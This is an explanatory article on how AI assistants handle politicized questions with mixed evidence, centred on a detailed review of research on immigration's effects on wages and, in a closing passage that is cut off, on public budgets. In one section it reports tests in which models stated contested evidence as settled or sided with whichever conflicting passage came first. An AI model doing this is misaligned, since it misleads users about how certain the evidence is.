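# How AI Assistants Should Answer Politicized Empirical Questions When the Evidence Is Mixed: The Case of Immigration, Wages and Public Budgets

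## What makes a factual question politicized, and what makes its evidence mixed?

People now ask AI assistants (chatbots that run on large language models) questions such as "Does immigration lower wages?" Economists have worked on this question for decades, and their estimates still differ. In the United States, people's answers also depend a good deal on their party. An assistant has to deal with both kinds of disagreement in a paragraph or two. It would be careless to infer from the partisan split that the evidence is weak, or from the economists' disagreement that the question is purely political.

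The four words don't specify whose wages, over what period, or compared with what. The wages could be those of all native-born workers, of natives who never finished high school, or of immigrants who came earlier. The period matters because a surge of arrivals can affect pay one way in its first year and another way after a decade, when firms have had time to invest and workers to change jobs or towns. "Lower" could mean lower relative to other workers' pay, or lower than what the same workers would have earned had nobody arrived. The exact quantity that a researcher sets out to estimate is called the *estimand*, and two users can type the same question but want different estimands.

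Often there is also a question that the user has not typed: should the country admit fewer people?

### Facts, values and parties

An *empirical question* is one that observation could in principle answer. A *value judgment* is a claim about what is good or fair, or about how much one outcome should count against another, and measurement alone can't settle it. Whether immigration lowers wages is an empirical question. Whether a small loss for some workers is acceptable in exchange for cheaper goods or a refugee's safety is a value judgment. So one person may accept that immigration lowers some wages and still want more of it, while another may think it has no effect on wages and want less of it for reasons unrelated to pay.

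An empirical question is *politicized* when people's answers to it correlate with their political party. You can infer almost nothing from this alone about how good the evidence is.

In the same two weeks of June 2026, Gallup asked Americans about facts, values and policy on immigration. Its published tables, *June Wave 1* (2026), show that on the factual question, 58% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats said legal immigration hurts job opportunities for US-born workers. On the value question, 91% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans called immigration a good thing for the country. On policy, 47% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans wanted more immigration. The gaps are 43, 41 and 37 points, so Republicans and Democrats were about as divided on this factual question as on values and policy. In a Pew Research Center survey (2025), a majority of Americans, including 79% of Republicans and Republican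 leaners, said that the two parties' voters cannot agree even on basic facts.

Policy views can also change a lot when the economics hasn't. The share of Republicans who want less immigration fell from 88% in 2024 to 48% in 2026, although the wage question was still unsettled. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong*, which reports these figures, attributes the drop to fewer illegal arrivals, a new administration and changed political messaging.

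People find it hard to tell fact from opinion, even when that is all they are asked to do. *Less Partisan but No More Competent* reports survey experiments that tested the idea that people asked to label a statement "fact" or "opinion" sometimes just report whether they agree with it. Respondents who were first allowed to say whether they agreed gave labels that were less partisan but no more accurate.

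Even with this distinction, an assistant's choice of which figure to report is partly a judgment about whose losses matter. An answer that gives only the average for all native workers hides a loss among high-school dropouts, while one that gives only the dropouts' figure makes a small group's loss look like everyone's, even if both figures are accurate. The assistant can avoid most of this problem by saying which group the figure describes.

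### Estimates, standard errors and intervals

Researchers can rarely measure everyone, so they measure a sample and work out a best guess at the true figure, called the *estimate*. Gallup estimates from a sample of 2,043 adults that 33% of Americans think legal immigration has a negative effect on job opportunities. A different sample of 2,043 adults would have produced a slightly different number. The *standard error* is the typical size of this chance variation. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.33 × 0.67 / 2,043), or about 1 percentage point.

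A *95% confidence interval* runs from roughly two standard errors below the estimate to two above it, which here is 31% to 35%. Gallup publishes a wider margin of ±3 points, or 30% to 36%, because it uses one margin for every question in the survey and because weighting the sample to match the population makes the estimates less precise. The "95%" means that if Gallup repeated the survey many times with new samples, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true share. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so a badly worded question can produce an interval that is entirely too high or too low.

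Wage studies yield the same kinds of number. In an invented example, native wages fall by 0.2% for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the workforce, with a standard error of 0.15. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.5% to a rise of about 0.1%. It would be wrong to summarize this as "no effect" because the interval includes zero, and also wrong to report only the 0.2% fall. The data are compatible with no effect and with a fall more than twice the size of the estimate.

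### Four states of evidence

The research on a question, considered apart from public opinion, can be in at least four different states. An assistant that mistakes one state for another will give a bad answer, even if it words the answer politely.

Some factual questions are settled but still politically disputed. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) gives two examples: Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the deficit rose under President Clinton, and Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say that inflation rose under President Reagan. Official statistics clearly show that both fell, so an assistant asked about either should simply give the answer.

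Other disagreements are only apparent, because the researchers measured different things. In February 2026, Napolitan News Service's *Impact of Barring Illegals From Jobs Leaves Voters Divided* (2026) reported that 46% of voters say hiring illegal immigrants lowers wages for working-class Americans. Gallup's closest comparable figure, from four months later, was the 33% above. Each survey has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin on the difference is a little over 4, and the 13-point gap is far too large to be sampling error. But both figures could be right, because Napolitan News Service asked registered voters about illegal immigrants and wages, while Gallup asked all adults about legal immigration and job opportunities.

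In a real disagreement, competent researchers study the same quantity and reach answers that cannot all be right. One example from survey research is whether partisans believe the wrong answers they give. In the 2013 working-paper version of their study, Bullock and colleagues paid respondents small sums for correct answers and for admitting "don't know". The gap between the parties shrank by about 55% and 60%, according to figures quoted in the magazine Inside Story. One interpretation is that much of the gap comes from people cheering for their side or giving the party line when they have no idea. Peterson and Iyengar concluded instead that the gaps reflect genuine differences in belief, according to Dolan (2020) in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*. Malka and Adelman reviewed the evidence in *Expressive Survey Responding* and judged the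 case for insincere answers limited. Part of the difficulty is that payment may bring out what people really think, or it may prompt them to guess which answer the researchers will pay for.

A *mixed literature* is a body of competent studies whose results differ by more than chance alone would explain. The research on immigration and wages fits this definition, though a fair part of its disagreement is only apparent.

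In other cases, there is too little evidence to disagree about. For example, nobody knows yet whether chatbots make their users more polarized. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on the research, describes the evidence that they may do so as "early", and also cites some evidence that they lower hostility. Saying that nobody knows yet is different from saying that experts are split, and very different from saying that there is no effect.

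A rough test helps to tell these cases apart. If two results that seem to clash could both be exactly right, the disagreement is only apparent. If they could not, the next step is to compare their confidence intervals. Intervals that are far apart point to real disagreement, whereas intervals wide enough to cover most of the plausible answers mean that there is too little evidence to say. The test can fail, because two studies with the same flaw will agree with each other, but it catches the most common mistakes.

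### False balance, false certainty and calibration

*False balance* means presenting positions as equally supported when the evidence favors one, as in "some say the deficit rose under Clinton, others say it fell". *False certainty* means stating an answer more firmly than the evidence allows, as in the unqualified claims "immigration has no effect on wages" and "immigration drives wages down". *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often claims held with that confidence turn out to be true. Of a hundred claims that a well-calibrated assistant rates as 80% likely, about eighty are true. Counting true claims works well when somebody can check them later, but much less well for the wage question, which is never finally settled.

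There is some direct evidence that assistants handle clear evidence better than conflicting evidence. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash) passages on where parties stood in the 2025 German and Dutch elections, and asked for a party's position on an issue. They then altered the evidence in controlled ways by removing the relevant passage, making it vague, or adding one that contradicted it. They scored the answers for faithfulness to the passages, impartiality, and whether the stated certainty matched the evidence.

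In the German data, the combined score averaged 97% when the evidence was clear, 86% when the passage was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when the passages conflicted. The models did best on impartiality, at 98%, but they often failed to flag the state of the evidence. When the passage was vague, they pointed out its limits only 61% of the time. Given two conflicting passages, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 Flash often committed to whichever came first, though they did not do this in the Dutch data.

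Two conflicting passages are a simplified version of a mixed literature, so the result is suggestive, but not conclusive, for the wage question. One can look up a party's position, the researchers planted the contradictions themselves, and other language models did the scoring without a human check. The tests also date from May and June 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Still, even a model that is strictly neutral between parties can report contested evidence as settled.

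### Where an assistant's answer comes from

Several things shape an assistant's answer on wages. The first is *pre-training*, in which the developer has the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The model learns about immigration from the newspaper columns and forum arguments in that collection as well as from the journal articles. The language of the question can also matter. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues and found that some stances reversed when the language of the prompt changed. Its explanation is that a prompt in Turkish, for example, probably draws more heavily on Turkish-language documents, which may more often take Turkey's side in a dispute with Greece over Aegean islands.

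In the next stage, *post-training*, people or automated graders score the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the graders give confident prose higher scores, the model will tend to write confidently whether or not the evidence justifies it. The developer then adds a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually doesn't see. An instruction to stay neutral on political topics can produce false balance when the model applies it to a settled question. Many assistants can also search the web, and their answers then depend on whether the search returns, for example, a careful literature review or an advocacy group's fact sheet.

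The user also contributes. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) shows through experiments that loaded terms and premises in a question shift the political stance of the reply.

All this matters more because so many people consult the same few assistants. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) reports that 44% of American adults say they ever use ChatGPT, compared with 24% for Google's Gemini and 17% for Microsoft's Copilot.

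Most of those people do not come to chatbots for politics. In the countries covered by the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents use chatbots for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source. But a third of those who get news this way also ask the chatbot how reliable a news source is. In the United States, 15% of registered voters planned in May 2026 to seek political information from chatbots, according to a poll in caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026).

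If one in a thousand of OpenAI's weekly users asked about immigration and wages, its models would give 1.2 million answers on the subject each week. Newspaper columnists also get the wage literature wrong, but they err in different directions, and readers can compare them. If one model tends to report only the average effect, or only the effect on the worst-hit group, the same omission can appear in many of those 1.2 million answers.

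## Why do studies of immigration and wages disagree?

Economists have found sizeable losses for native workers, no effect, and small gains, often starting from the same theory. Dustmann, Schönberg and Stuhler (2016), in *The Impact of Immigration*, argue that many of these findings don't actually conflict, because the studies estimate different quantities. But economists also disagree when they try to estimate the same quantity, most famously in the case of the Cuban refugees who arrived in Miami in 1980.

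### The standard model

Firms combine capital, such as machines and buildings, with several types of labor. When immigration adds workers of one type, an extra worker of that type becomes worth less to employers, so that type's wage falls. Capital earns a higher return because there are more workers to use it. Workers whose skills complement those of the immigrants also gain. For example, a restaurant chain that can find more cooks may open more branches and need more managers.

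Dustmann and colleagues write this down for workers sorted by education and, within each education group, by experience. If natives work the same amount whatever the wage, the percentage change in a group's wage is

−*kT* − (*E* − *T*)/*σ* − (*C* − *E*)/*τ*

Here *T* is the percentage by which immigration increases the total labor supply, *E* is the increase within the group's education level, and *C* is the increase among workers with the same education and experience. The *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, measures how easily employers can replace workers of one education level with workers of another, and *τ* measures the same for experience levels. When replacement is easy, both elasticities are large and relative wages barely change.

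The term −*kT* is the same for everybody, and its size depends on capital. The formula for *k* is *αλ*/(1 − *α* + *λ*), where *α* is capital's share of output and *λ* measures how steeply the price of capital rises as firms use more of it. If investors supply as much capital as firms want at the going price, *λ* and *k* are zero and the average wage does not change. Economists usually treat this case as the long run. If the stock of capital cannot grow, *k* equals *α*. Dustmann, Schönberg and Stuhler point out in *Companion Appendix to The Impact of Immigration* that capital's share therefore limits how far the average wage can fall. With a share of one-third, 1% more labor can lower the average wage by at most 0.33%.

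An invented example shows how many correct answers one economy can produce. Suppose that immigration adds 10% to low-educated labor and nothing to high-educated labor, that low-educated workers earn 40% of all wages, and that *σ* is 2. Total labor, weighted by pay, rises by 4%. Once capital has adjusted, low-educated natives earn 3% less, high-educated natives earn 2% more, and the average stays where it was. If capital is fixed and its share is one-third, everyone earns a further 1.3% less. A researcher could report any of these figures:

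| What the study estimates | Capital has adjusted | Capital is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Low-educated wages relative to high-educated wages, per 1% rise in relative supply | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Low-educated natives' wages, per 1% more labor | −0.75 | −1.08 |
| High-educated natives' wages, per 1% more labor | +0.5 | +0.17 |
| All natives' wages, per 1% more labor | 0 | −0.33 |

The top row shows a *relative effect*, which compares one group's wages with another's. The other rows show *total effects*, which count every channel through which immigration changes a group's pay. A study that measures only the relative effect does not show whether the average native loses, because the relative effect is −0.5 either way.

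### Relative effects, total effects and the designs behind them

George Borjas (2003) grouped workers across the whole United States by education and experience, and tested whether wages grew more slowly in the groups that took in more immigrants. He controlled for each year, and for each education level and each experience level in each year, so that he would not attribute the effects of recessions or the rising value of a degree to immigration. Those controls also remove any effect that immigration has on all workers, or on all high school dropouts. The remaining estimate is the effect on, say, inexperienced dropouts relative to experienced dropouts, which is −1/*τ* in the formula.

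Joseph Altonji and David Card (1991) compared metropolitan areas. Regional studies like theirs relate the wages of one group, such as dropouts, to the arrival of immigrants of all kinds. They have no control that absorbs a city's overall inflow, so the estimate includes competition from similar workers, gains from complementary ones, and the effect of any shortage of capital. This total effect is probably the closest to what most people mean when they ask whether immigration lowers wages. Dustmann and colleagues, who have used the regional design themselves, consider it the most useful for policy.

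Comparisons between cities can miss wage losses caused by immigration because immigrants tend to move to cities where wages are already rising. Researchers usually try to correct for this by predicting each city's arrivals from where earlier immigrants settled, but this method fails if whatever attracted the earlier immigrants is still pushing wages up. Natives and firms also move between cities, which spreads the effect of immigration to the comparison cities.

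Card (2001) combined the two approaches by comparing skill groups within cities, using occupations as the groups. Most later studies of this type use education. Controlling for each city's trend removes the effect of its overall inflow, along with everything else that affected all its workers. The result is again a relative effect, this time between skill groups (−1/*σ* where the groups are education levels). Subtracting one group's total effect from another's gives the relative effect, but relative effects alone are not enough to recover the total effects.

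Dustmann and colleagues tabulate estimates from each design. The selection below includes the studies above, as well as later work by Card and Giovanni Peri (2016), Borjas (2006), Dustmann, Frattini and Preston (2013) on Britain, and Foged and Peri (2016) on Denmark. An estimate of −0.57 means roughly that wages fall by 0.57% for each percentage point of immigrants added, although the studies define the inflow differently.

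| Study | Design | Whose wages | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borjas (2003) | National skill cells | Native men, US | −0.57 | 0.16 |
| Card and Peri (2016) | National skill cells | Native men, US | −0.12 | 0.13 |
| Card (2001) | Mixture | Native men, US | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Borjas (2006) | Mixture | Natives, US | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| Altonji and Card (1991) | Regions | Low-educated natives, US | −1.21 | 0.34 |
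| Foged and Peri (2016) | Regions | Low-educated natives, Denmark | +1.80 | 0.64 |
| Dustmann, Frattini and Preston (2013) | Regions | All natives, UK | +0.40 | 0.11 |
| Dustmann, Frattini and Preston (2013) | Regions | Natives at the 10th percentile of pay, UK | −0.52 | 0.18 |

Borjas and Card are on opposite sides of the Miami dispute, yet with the mixture design Borjas's estimate is slightly closer to zero than Card's, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing the gap to the economists' politics. The British study finds a gain for the average native and a loss near the bottom of the pay scale in the same data, so "immigration raised wages" and "immigration lowered the wages of the poorest-paid" are both fair descriptions of it. The American and Danish estimates for low-educated natives are much too far apart for sampling error to explain, but they could both be right because they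 come from different countries and decades.

The gap between Borjas's estimate and Card and Peri's is harder to explain. They used the same design, and when Borjas repeated his analysis in 2014 with the same sources and years as Card and Peri, 1960 to 2011, he got an estimate of −0.53 with a standard error of 0.10. The difference comes largely from how they measured the inflow of immigrants. Borjas used immigrants' share of all workers in the cell, which also rises when natives leave. Card and Peri used another measure, and most of the effect disappeared.

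All these figures describe wages, but immigration can also affect employment. If natives respond to lower pay by moving away or stopping work, wages fall less and native employment falls more. In the extreme case, wages do not change and each immigrant displaces one native. Estimates collected by Dustmann and colleagues suggest that a 1% pay cut in one US metropolitan area reduces the number of workers there by between 1.5% and 5%. The national figure is around 0.25%, because it is much easier to leave a city than to stop working. Regional studies should therefore find smaller wage effects than national ones, even when both are correct. If low-skilled natives leave work more readily than others, their wages can even rise relative to everyone else's while they lose the most jobs. A finding of no effect on wages should therefore be reported with an estimate of the effect on employment.

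### Immigrants in jobs below their qualifications

Studies that sort workers by skill need a way to identify which natives an immigrant competes with. Most use years of schooling and age. But a Polish surgeon who lacks a British license or fluent English may work as a nurse for some years, an example of what economists call *downgrading*. A study that counts this surgeon among the highly educated misidentifies the natives the surgeon competes with.

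Immigrants often work in jobs below their qualifications. Dustmann and colleagues find that recent immigrants earned 17.9% less than natives of the same age, sex and education in Germany, 15.5% less in the United States and 12.9% less in Britain. By education, 69.7% of new arrivals in Britain were highly skilled, but only 24.6% were when judged by their actual jobs and wages, and most did low-skilled work.

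In the United States the bigger problem is experience, because employers give little credit for years worked abroad. Dustmann and colleagues calculate that, for immigrants who arrived around 2000, this would make the national skill-cell estimate more than twice as negative as the true relative effect. That does not justify simply halving Borjas's −0.57, because the calculation covers immigrants in their first two years in the country, when downgrading is worst, and the bias is smaller in data collected once a decade, like his. Regional studies avoid the problem because they do not assign immigrants to skill groups.

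The same mistake can push results the other way. Gianmarco Ottaviano and Peri (2012) used a *structural* approach, estimating the elasticities in a version of the standard model and then using the model to calculate how immigration affected wages. Their version allows immigrants and natives with the same education and experience to be imperfect substitutes, so that new immigrants compete mainly with earlier ones. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two groups at about 20, which makes them close but not perfect substitutes. Immigration increased total labor by 11.4% from 1990 to 2006, and the model implies that this raised natives' wages by 0.6% with capital fully adjusted. That is a gain of about 0.05% for each 1% of extra labor, compared with a loss of about 0.6% for earlier immigrants.

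The gain for natives depends heavily on that elasticity. If an immigrant surgeon works as a nurse, the data show a "highly educated" worker whose pay does not move with that of native surgeons. The two look like imperfect substitutes, when the immigrant is a perfect substitute for a native nurse. Dustmann and colleagues conclude that in the US, such downgrading probably leads skill-cell studies to overstate natives' losses and structural studies to understate them. Classifying immigrants by their education rather than their job may therefore account for part of the gap between −0.57 and +0.05.

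### The Mariel boatlift

On April 20, 1980, Fidel Castro announced that Cubans could leave for the United States from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 did, most of them within weeks, and more than 60% settled in Miami. Economists like this episode because the refugees left when Castro let them and went to a city where many Cubans already lived, rather than choosing Miami for its wages.

Card's influential 1990 study compared Miami with Atlanta, Los Angeles, Houston and Tampa-St. Petersburg, and found no sign that the 1980 Mariel boatlift of Cuban refugees had lowered wages. Borjas, in *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos* (2017), objected that it had not looked closely enough at the workers most exposed to competition from the refugees, about 60% of whom had not finished high school. By his count, the refugees increased Miami's workforce by 8.4% but the number of high-school dropouts in it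 by 18.4%. He found that dropouts' wages in Miami fell by 10 to 30% relative to those in other cities and recovered by 1990.

Peri and Yasenov (2015) also looked at dropouts, in much the same surveys and years, but reached the same conclusion as Card. In the table by Dustmann and colleagues, Borjas's early estimate is a 2.63% fall in wages for each 1% increase in Miami's workforce (standard error 1.08), while Peri and Yasenov's is a 0.56% rise (standard error 0.73). For an 8% increase in the workforce, those estimates imply a 21% fall and a rise of about 4%. The 95% confidence intervals for the two estimates are wide enough to overlap slightly, between about −0.9% and −0.5%.

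Most of the difference comes from whom each study counts as a low-skilled native. Borjas kept only non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 59 without a diploma. Peri and Yasenov included women, Hispanics who were not Cuban, and workers as young as 16. Borjas excluded women because they were entering work at different rates in different cities. He excluded Hispanics because the Current Population Survey (CPS), the government's monthly household survey, did not record country of birth until 1994, and about half of the additional Hispanic workers in 1990 were immigrants who had arrived during the 1980s. He excluded younger workers because most 16- to 18-year-olds without a diploma were still at school. These reasons are sensible, but the exclusions leave only 15 to 27 Miami men in the March CPS in each year from 1976 to 1989.

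His own robustness checks show how much the estimates depend on these choices. The figures below are his estimates of how much dropouts' wages in Miami fell relative to other cities between 1977–79 and 1981–86. They are converted here from logarithms to percentages. The monthly CPS files cover more people than the March survey and record pay in the current main job, while the March survey records earnings over the previous year.

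| Miami compared with | Men, March CPS | Men, monthly CPS | Men and women, March CPS | Men and women, monthly CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card's four cities | 24% | 7% | 17% | 4% |
| Four cities with similar job growth before 1980 | 30% | 12% | 20% | 7% |
| A weighted blend of cities resembling Miami before 1980 | 29% | 14% | 16% | 7% |
| All 43 other cities | 24% | 8% | 17% | 4% |

Every estimate shows a fall in wages, which supports Borjas. He discusses the choice of comparison cities at length, but it changes the estimate by at most seven points. He fairly objects that Card chose his four cities partly because their job growth resembled Miami's after the boatlift, which could hide some of the damage. Even so, switching from the March survey to the monthly one cuts the estimated fall by at least half, whichever cities he uses. Borjas traces about half of that gap to differences in how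 the surveys measure work and pay.

The definition of "low-skilled" matters too. Card's broader group was everyone with a high-school education or less. Borjas finds no unusual change in the wages of Miami's high-school graduates, so including them would dilute any effect on dropouts. In a 2019 reply to critics, Borjas argues that nobody would measure the effect of an influx of Soviet mathematicians on everyone who had been to college.

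Clemens and Hunt's *The labor market effects of refugee waves* (2017) instead attributes the wage loss to a change in who was sampled. The share of black men among Borjas's Miami dropouts in the March survey jumped at about the time of the boatlift, for unrelated reasons. Black dropouts earned less than other dropouts, so the average wage fell even if nobody's pay did. Clemens adds, in a passage quoted in Offsetting Behaviour's *cps and marial boatlift* (2017), that both the jump in the black share and the estimated wage loss are three times larger in the March survey than in the monthly one. One would expect this pattern if the change in the sample caused the estimated loss.

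Borjas answered that the black share of the sample rose too early to explain the fall in wages. It went from 36% to 63% between the 1978 and 1979 earnings years, before any refugee arrived, then stayed between 63% and 67% until 1983, while wages fell steeply. When he dropped all the data from before 1979, the estimated loss for 1984–86 hardly changed. This is a good argument about the first few years, but it works less well for the years when wages were lowest, because the black share was 91% in 1984, in a sample of 16 men.

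Borjas also tried adjusting for race directly. Compared with all other cities, his March estimate for 1984–86 is −0.39 in logarithms, a fall of about a third. It shrinks to −0.25 if he assumes that black workers earn less than white workers by the same proportion everywhere, and to −0.003 if he lets every combination of city, education, age and race have its own average wage in each year. He objects that this last adjustment removes any real harm that the boatlift did to black workers in particular, but it removes nearly all other effects too. A regression's errors average zero within every group that has its own term, so the method would give an answer near zero whatever had happened in Miami, and neither side can use it as evidence.

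The two sides disagree about how much less black dropouts earned than white dropouts in Miami, and whether the boatlift widened that gap. A sample of about 20 men a year, only a handful of them white, is too small to settle this. Clemens, writing for the Center for Global Development, accepts that some of the evidence is compatible with either a negative effect or none. Borjas admits that the pattern over time does not fit the model well. The loss should have been largest at the start, but it peaked around 1985. It also should not have vanished by 1990 unless the relative numbers of low- and high-skilled workers had changed again. Miami also had deadly riots in May 1980 and a booming drug trade, which may have affected wages too. A moderate loss for dropouts seems quite possible, but the Miami data are too limited to support a finding of either no effect or a 30% loss.

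### Adding up 2,992 estimates

*Does Immigration Affect Native Wages?* (Nedoncelle, Marchal and colleagues, 2025) is the largest meta-analysis, or statistical study of other studies' results, on this question. It covers 2,992 estimates from 88 studies published between 1985 and 2023. The average estimate is −0.15, with a standard deviation of 1.17. Of the 2,712 estimates in the main regressions, 1,623 are negative and 1,089 are positive.

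The −0.15 average is a poor number to quote because it combines estimates in different units. Many are *semi-elasticities*, the percentage change in native wages when immigrants' share of the workforce rises by one percentage point. Others are *elasticities*, the percentage change in wages when the number of immigrants rises by 1%, which is usually a far smaller inflow. Converting as many estimates as possible gives an average semi-elasticity of −0.27 and an average elasticity of −0.03. Taken at face value, −0.27 means that native wages fall by about 1.3% when the immigrant share rises from 10% to 15%.

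Even −0.27 is an imperfect summary, because it combines relative effects with total effects, and only seven of the studies use the purely regional design that gives total effects. It is also calculated across estimates rather than studies, so a study that reports hundreds of estimates counts far more than one that reports two.

The spread of the results is more informative than their average. The *I²* statistic, the share of variation among results that sampling error does not explain, is 96%. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because many older studies probably understated their standard errors and so made sampling error look smaller than it was. But differences remain after Nedoncelle and colleagues account for country, period and method. In one version of their analysis, the remaining standard deviation between studies is about 0.33, which is larger than the average effect.

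Some of the variation fits the standard model. Estimates for low-skilled natives are much less likely to be positive when the immigrants are low-skilled than when they are highly skilled. Correcting for immigrants' tendency to choose prosperous places also makes a positive estimate less likely, by about 26 percentage points, though the average estimate hardly changes. The effect of study design is less clear. Dustmann and colleagues found that national skill-cell studies gave more negative results than mixture studies, but the main analysis by Nedoncelle and colleagues found the opposite. When Nedoncelle and colleagues look only at elasticities, the skill-cell studies are again more negative, so the comparison also depends on the choice of units.

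*Publication bias* arises when journals or authors favor statistically significant results. The evidence for it in studies of immigration and wages is mixed. Larger samples tend to give more significant results, as expected without such selection, but the link is weaker when the test uses each study's median estimate instead of its first. Less precise studies report systematically different effects, even after controls for study quality, which is a possible sign of bias. Leading journals publish negative estimates more often than other outlets do.

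The meta-analysis also excludes before-and-after comparisons, such as Card's work on Mariel, because they often do not report the size of the inflow in a usable form. It therefore cannot be cited to settle the dispute over Miami. Structural calculations such as Ottaviano and Peri's are excluded too. The working paper's abstract describes the average effect as "centred around zero". The abstract of the journal version, *Does immigration affect native wages?* (Aubry, Héricourt and colleagues, 2025), drops that phrase and stresses how much the estimates vary.

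An earlier meta-analysis, by Longhi, Nijkamp and Poot (2005), covered 18 studies and found a small negative effect. Some later accounts report that effect as a wage loss of 0.119% for each percentage-point increase in the share of immigrants, while Nedoncelle and colleagues report it as 0.6%. An assistant that takes either figure from a secondary account could be wrong by a factor of five.

### Places and people

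Most of these studies compare a region's workers in one year with a different group of workers there in a later year. Suppose two natives in a town earn $10 an hour and eight earn $20, for an average of $18. Immigrants arrive, everyone's pay falls by 1%, and one of the low-paid natives leaves. The natives' average wage rises to $18.70, even though everyone who stayed took a pay cut. Clemens and Hunt argue that the Miami result has the same problem, but with the bias in the opposite direction.

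Dustmann, Otten and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Immigration on Places and People*, deal with this by following individual workers. After the fall of the Berlin Wall, Germany let Czech workers commute to jobs in border districts but not live there. German social security records cover the whole workforce and follow each person over time, so the researchers could separate what happened to a district from what happened to the people already working there when the Czechs arrived.

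RFBerlin's *Immigration, Jobs and Wages* reports very different effects on local employment and on the natives who already had jobs. For each percentage point that Czech commuters added to a district's workforce, native employment there was 0.87% lower after three years. Yet natives who already had jobs were only 0.14 percentage points more likely to be out of work, and that difference was gone after five years. About 88% of the fall in employment came from natives who would otherwise have taken jobs in the district. Natives who kept working there earned 0.19% less than they would have done, but the average native wage in the district stayed flat because those who dropped out of local employment were mostly low-paid. The loss was modest, given that the pay of those who stayed grew by about 19% over the same three years.

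The harm fell more heavily on workers over 50, who were more likely to lose their jobs, and on people already out of work, who found it harder to get a job and lost more pay when they did. In districts with more Czech commuters, a larger share of natives ended up in complex jobs because fewer natives took routine ones. Other researchers have interpreted this shift as natives moving up in response to competition, but the records show no sign of individual workers moving up. Some young people did respond by starting apprenticeships.

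This is one policy in one country, and the commuters spent most of their wages at home in what was then Czechoslovakia, so they created little demand for German workers. Immigrants who settle also spend money on rent and groceries where they work, so their effect on jobs could well be milder. The measurement problem applies more widely, because a regional study can find no change in average wages even if some workers' wages fell.

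### What economists accept and what they dispute

Most of these economists accept that immigration has a small effect on the average native's wage, particularly once firms have had time to invest. In *Do immigrant workers depress the wages of native workers?* (IZA World of Labor), Peri reviews thirty years of research and describes most estimates as small and their average as essentially zero. Clemens and Hunt also call a small average effect the consensus. Borjas's results for Miami do not contradict it, since he finds large losses only among dropouts. There is also fairly wide agreement that new immigrants compete most directly with earlier ones, whose wages may fall even where natives' wages do not.

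The dispute is mainly about the least-educated natives. IZA World of Labor lists "little evidence" of losses for them among its key findings. Borjas calculates from Miami data that each 1% increase in the number of dropouts lowers dropouts' wages by 0.5 to 1.5%, and the British estimate for the lowest-paid tenth is also clearly negative. The answer depends partly on technical questions that remain open: how closely immigrants and natives with the same schooling compete, whether past settlement reliably predicts where immigrants would have gone anyway, and how quickly capital adjusts. Studies of wages also leave out people who aren't earning any, and in the German records the people who lost most were those without a job when the immigrants came.

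## Why do estimates of immigrants' effect on public budgets disagree?

*Immigrants' Recent Effects on Government Budgets* (Bier, Howard and Salazar 2026), a Cato Institute white paper, estimates that immigrants left American governments $14.5 trillion better off between 1994 and 2023. In testimony to Congress, Camarota (2024) of the Center for Immigration Studies (CIS) estimated that each illegal immigrant costs taxpayers about $68,000 over a lifetime. Both estimates build on the same study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government.

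Economists who study immigrants' effect on public budgets mostly use the same government surveys. They calculate the *net fiscal effect*, which is the taxes a person or group pays minus the public spending attributed to them, over a stated period and at a stated level of government. Most of their disagreement is about which taxes and which spending to attribute to immigrants, whereas economists who study wages often disagree about what happened to people's pay.

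Two think tanks used versions of the same model and got estimates about $6 trillion apart for the same immigrants. In Di Martino (2024), the Manhattan Institute estimated that the recent surge in immigration would cost the federal government $1.15 trillion over the immigrants' lifetimes. The Cato Institute changed what it considered mistakes in the model and got a gain of $4.9 trillion. A few of the mistakes were real, and Di Martino has since corrected how his model handled tax credits and interest. But whether most of the choices in these models are right depends on the question being asked.

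### One household, four balances

A hypothetical immigrant household with children in school pays $20,000 a year in taxes and uses $12,000 a year in public services, not counting schooling.

| What the account includes | Yearly balance |
|---|---|
| Taxes and the services above | +$8,000 |
| The same, with $10,000 for defense and debt interest | −$2,000 |
| The same as the first row, with $13,000 of schooling | −$5,000 |
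| Everything | −$15,000 |

Each row is the correct answer to a different question. The first is roughly what the government would lose this year if the parents had not come, with the children's schooling counted separately. The second shows whether the parents pay for an equal share of everything the government does. The third shows what the whole family adds to or takes from this year's budget, assuming the country would have spent the same on defense and interest without them.

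Estimates also depend on which level of government they cover. Suppose that $13,000 of the taxes and $7,000 of the services are federal, and that local government pays for the school. The federal budget then gains $6,000 whether or not the estimate includes schooling. State and local budgets gain $2,000 if the estimate leaves schooling out and lose $11,000 if it includes it.

### Defense and debt interest

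The *marginal cost* of a resident is the extra money that governments spend because that person is there. The *average cost* is each resident's equal share of total spending. The two are about the same for school lunches but very different for nuclear submarines, because the navy doesn't buy another submarine when a family arrives. The difference is clearest for interest on government debt from before the family came, since nothing the family does can change it.

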